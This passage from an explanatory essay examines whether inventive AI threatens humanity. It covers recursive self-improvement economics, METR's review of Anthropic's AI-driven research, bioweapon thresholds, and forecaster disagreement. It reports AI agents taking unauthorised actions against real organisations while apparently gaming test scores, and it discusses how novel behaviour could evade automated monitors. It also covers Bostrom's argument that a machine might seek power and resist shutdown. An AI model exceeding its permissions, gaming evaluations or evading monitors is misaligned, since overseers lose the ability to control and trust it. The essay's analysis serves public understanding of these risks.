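The gains can also shrink. If each round improves the machines by only half as much as the last, even endless rounds add up to only twice the gain from the first. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the more general point that a feedback loop doesn't by itself imply any particular rate of growth, and that limits on computing power, energy, data or experiments may slow it down.

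### When AI research would sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examined whether AI progress would now keep accelerating without more researchers or computer chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. The team, mostly economists, started from the observation that in other industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

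Their calculation begins with algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. The time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. On the figures the team chose, efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled every year. So by the time algorithms were ten times as efficient, keeping up the same rate of progress took about ten times the effort. For the process to sustain itself, the better AI would have to supply that extra effort.

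To estimate how much better the AI would be, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, algorithms ten times as efficient would raise the score by about 15 points. If those 15 points have to multiply research effort by ten, each point has to increase that effort by roughly 15%.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since said in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

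This conclusion is rather fragile. Another estimate in the same paper puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the fourfold gain would exceed. But the researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, since it comes from people judging their own productivity. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point, below either threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for settling whether the acceleration has begun.

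The researchers also point out that AI may help with only some parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall by only half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI became able to improve the other process too.

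The number of experiments a company can run may be a more important limit. By one estimate, about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If AI produced ideas ten times as fast but the company could run no more experiments, most of the ideas would have to wait. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, and there is some evidence that models are improving at this. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But Opus 4.8, a later model, made bad choices in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, so doing well on single decisions may not carry over to a six-day project.

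Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow abilities, such as optimising software and solving mathematical problems, where a computer can check the answer. Progress in messier work might remain slow, which would make this intelligence explosion quite unlike the one Good had in mind.

### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Outsiders know little about how much AI contributes to AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the evidence comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

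Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on one test of reproducing research results, AI systems went from succeeding about 20% of the time in 2024 to nearly always succeeding 15 months later. In September 2026, the company announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by Epoch AI. "Leads" is level 4, at which AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The word is slightly misleading, because a person still decides what the task is. At level 5, AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution with nobody involved. Anthropic found no work at that level. It used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other internal records.

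Anthropic said in September that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR has since published an outside review, based on work with the company from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers had access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding, published on 5 November, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

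METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, though it is very unsure of that number. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, some saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

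Both findings may be right, since METR included newer models and a recent doubling isn't yet a sustained one. The index could also exaggerate the change, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR could cite little of its evidence publicly because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

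Independent access matters because a company's published evidence can make its conclusion look weaker or stronger than it is. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and said the report's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still accepted that conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any key area of research.

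The pace of progress can double once without continuing to double. If people and AI together now finish in six months what used to take a year, and continue to take six months, then *f* returns to 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that progress can be rapid without being self-reinforcing, and that it can also become self-reinforcing before anyone sees an acceleration. The paper adds that improvements shared between organisations could sustain the process across an industry even if no company could do so alone, so one company's figures could be falsely reassuring.

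None of this shows that the resulting machines would harm anyone. Very rapid acceleration would be dangerous mainly because people would have little time to notice a fault in one generation of machines before that generation helped build the next.

### Known weapons and new ones

An inventive machine could also endanger people by helping someone make a weapon. Anthropic's safety policy has separate thresholds for existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and novel ones (CB-2). In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the company treated the model as having reached the first threshold but not the second, and it took the same position in September. A company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without having shown that the model could help someone make such a weapon.

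The first kind of danger involves very little invention. Somebody who wants to copy an existing weapon needs knowledge, materials, skill and patience. A model might help with the knowledge just by repeating what experts already know, clearly and at any hour. The ability to produce something new matters much more for CB-2. A novel weapon could be worse because nobody would have prepared a treatment or a way to detect it, and it is easier to imagine one threatening all of humanity.

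Anthropic had come closer to the second threshold in June, when it wrote that its more powerful Mythos 5 could, without safeguards, "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. "Well-resourced" suggests that the main beneficiaries would be people who already have laboratories and trained staff. That group is smaller than everyone with an internet connection, but it is still a concern.

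The best evidence on unskilled users comes from a trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone for a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with language models completed the main sequence, compared with about 7% of the others. On a typical single task, the researchers estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

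The percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect. It also used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much better ones since. Advice in words probably still doesn't quickly replace hands-on practice. The trial did not test whether a model could help an expert or design anything new.

Defenders can also use inventive machines to develop vaccines or find weaknesses in software before criminals do. Whether they keep up depends a lot on timing. A program can propose a treatment in an afternoon, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. Defenders also have to protect everyone from many possible weapons, while an attacker needs to find only one.

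### A goal reached the wrong way

Karl Sims's virtual creatures gained speed by falling over because he had not thought to forbid it in his scoring rule. The same can happen with any goal that people specify incompletely, which is nearly every goal. An employee told to shorten a hospital's waiting list knows without asking that she shouldn't do it by cancelling the sickest patients' appointments. An AI system may have the same information and still take the shortcut if its training rewarded a shorter list more than anything else.

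Inventiveness makes this harder to prevent. Suppose one in a thousand of the possible methods for reaching some goal causes a harm that nobody thought to forbid. A system that evaluates ten methods has about a 1% chance of finding a harmful one, whereas a system that evaluates 10,000 will almost certainly find several. The system will use a harmful method if it chooses only by score and that method scores higher than the harmless ones.

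Nick Bostrom and others have extended this into an argument about survival. Almost any goal is easier for a machine to reach if it has more money and computing power and is not switched off. A sufficiently capable machine could therefore resist people who were in its way, even if it did not hate them. The psychologist Steven Pinker replies that the human drive to dominate comes from natural selection, and that an artificial intelligence need not share it. This is a good answer to the suggestion that machines would want power for its own sake. It is less effective against Bostrom's argument, in which a machine seeks power as a means to its goal. But that argument assumes the machine would pursue its goal without much regard for anything else, and developers try to train models not to do this.

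In several tests in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations outside the test. Some people see this as a sign that the agents had misaligned goals, since nobody had told them to act this way. Others, including Narayanan and Kapoor, mainly see a failure of supervision that known precautions would have prevented. METR, which investigated the best-known case, concluded that the OpenAI agents seemed mostly to be trying to work out how the test would score them.

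These readings conflict less than they seem to. Poor security explains why the agents could do what they did, but not why they tried. Their attempts don't show that they were hostile or had any lasting aim of their own, because an agent that pursues a good score too single-mindedly could behave the same way. Researchers could test these explanations by giving agents clear limits and close supervision, then counting how often they still try to get around them. If the attempts stopped, bad instructions would be largely to blame. If the agents kept trying, and especially if they tried less when they had reason to think someone was watching, the problem would be behavior they learned in training.

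Anthropic has become less sure about its own models. In its July card for Opus 5, it judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low. Its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

Supervising so many agents is also hard. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one action in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total, though many may have been harmless mistakes. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at only about 50 of them.

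So machines do nearly all the monitoring, which is probably unavoidable with so many agents. Automated monitors don't become less attentive over time, but they learn what to look for largely from past misbehaviour, so an inventive agent is most likely to evade them by doing something new. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. The evaluators can't read a billion decisions either, but their access should help people judge whether the monitors work.

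### What the forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. The best-known figures, which are already old, come from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 0.38%.

AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When it asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The survey is therefore better evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously than of how large the danger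 is.

More recent forecasts tend to concern the pace of progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that one broad measure of progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. METR's finding at Anthropic concerns a different measure, but it makes the lower forecasts look a little cautious. Anthropic's value depends partly on such progress, which is a reason to give Clark's estimate less weight, but not to ignore it.

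Informed people disagree widely about whether AI threatens human survival. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired opposing arguments about existential risk, the conclusions were incompatible in 82% of pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships.

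People who disagreed about the danger to human survival mostly differed in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and seldom in their values or their view of current facts. In one comparison, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed on what AI could do at the time and that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

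LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that filters out manipulative messages from other AI systems, much as a spam filter does. He also thinks discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting lead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent machine to perpetual motion. He thinks such control would require the most complicated software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, and people would get no second chance.

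Yampolskiy sets a very high standard. He needs to show that a single bug would be fatal, not just that there will always be some, since aircraft software has bugs too and most of them don't bring down the plane. LeCun's argument depends on there being time to respond. People could take years to improve email filters because spam doesn't kill anyone. So far, the incidents of 2026 fit LeCun's view better, since people found out what the agents had done and contained them. The incidents would also fit Yampolskiy's view if the agents were not yet capable enough to avoid being caught.

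The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to discuss the risk from AI for weeks. Afterwards, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. The podcast study covers guests on only one show, and language models filled in many of their unstated premises. But both studies suggest that most of the dispute is about what will happen, and evidence can eventually change people's views on that.

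### Would creativity be dangerous on its own?

A model that can prove theorems nobody has proved before might be extremely creative. If it had only an offline library and a program that checks its proofs, it couldn't harm anyone unless a person used its output. With a network connection, a goal and permission to run its own commands, the same model could do harm without that person, although it would be no more creative.

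Machines can also be dangerous without being creative. A computer worm repeats the same attack on one machine after another, and a false alarm from a missile warning system could start a nuclear war. Creativity is therefore neither enough to make a machine dangerous nor always necessary. It does make a machine harder to predict. Engineers can block a worm once they understand its attack, but they can't list in advance everything an inventive machine might try.

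The danger seems to come from combining that unpredictability with goals, access, speed and numbers. Goals determine what the machine uses its inventions for, and access determines what they can affect. Speed and numbers determine whether people can respond. A human inventor with a terrible idea usually has to sleep, find helpers and buy equipment, which gives others chances to notice. Thousands of copies of an agent can work without sleeping or recruiting anyone. Deutsch expects the good ideas of creative machines to keep competing with the bad ones. They may, but in human societies that competition developed among people who think at roughly the same speed.

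Creativity can also reduce danger. Good wrote during the Cold War that survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, presumably because he thought people faced other threats that they might not manage alone. A machine that helped to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war could save more lives than it endangered. Refusing to build inventive machines would mean giving up such help, but this supports building them quickly only if their makers can control them, as Good's own condition implies.

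All this suggests limiting what an inventive machine can do rather than how inventive it is. An AI that assists chemists could propose compounds without being able to order them, and one that does mathematics doesn't need access to servers. These limits barely reduce a system's usefulness when people want only its ideas. They reduce it far more in AI research, where the point of automation is for the system to run its own experiments, change the code and work faster than people could. A company that wants AI to improve AI therefore has a strong reason to give its most inventive systems broad access to the computers on which it trains their successors.
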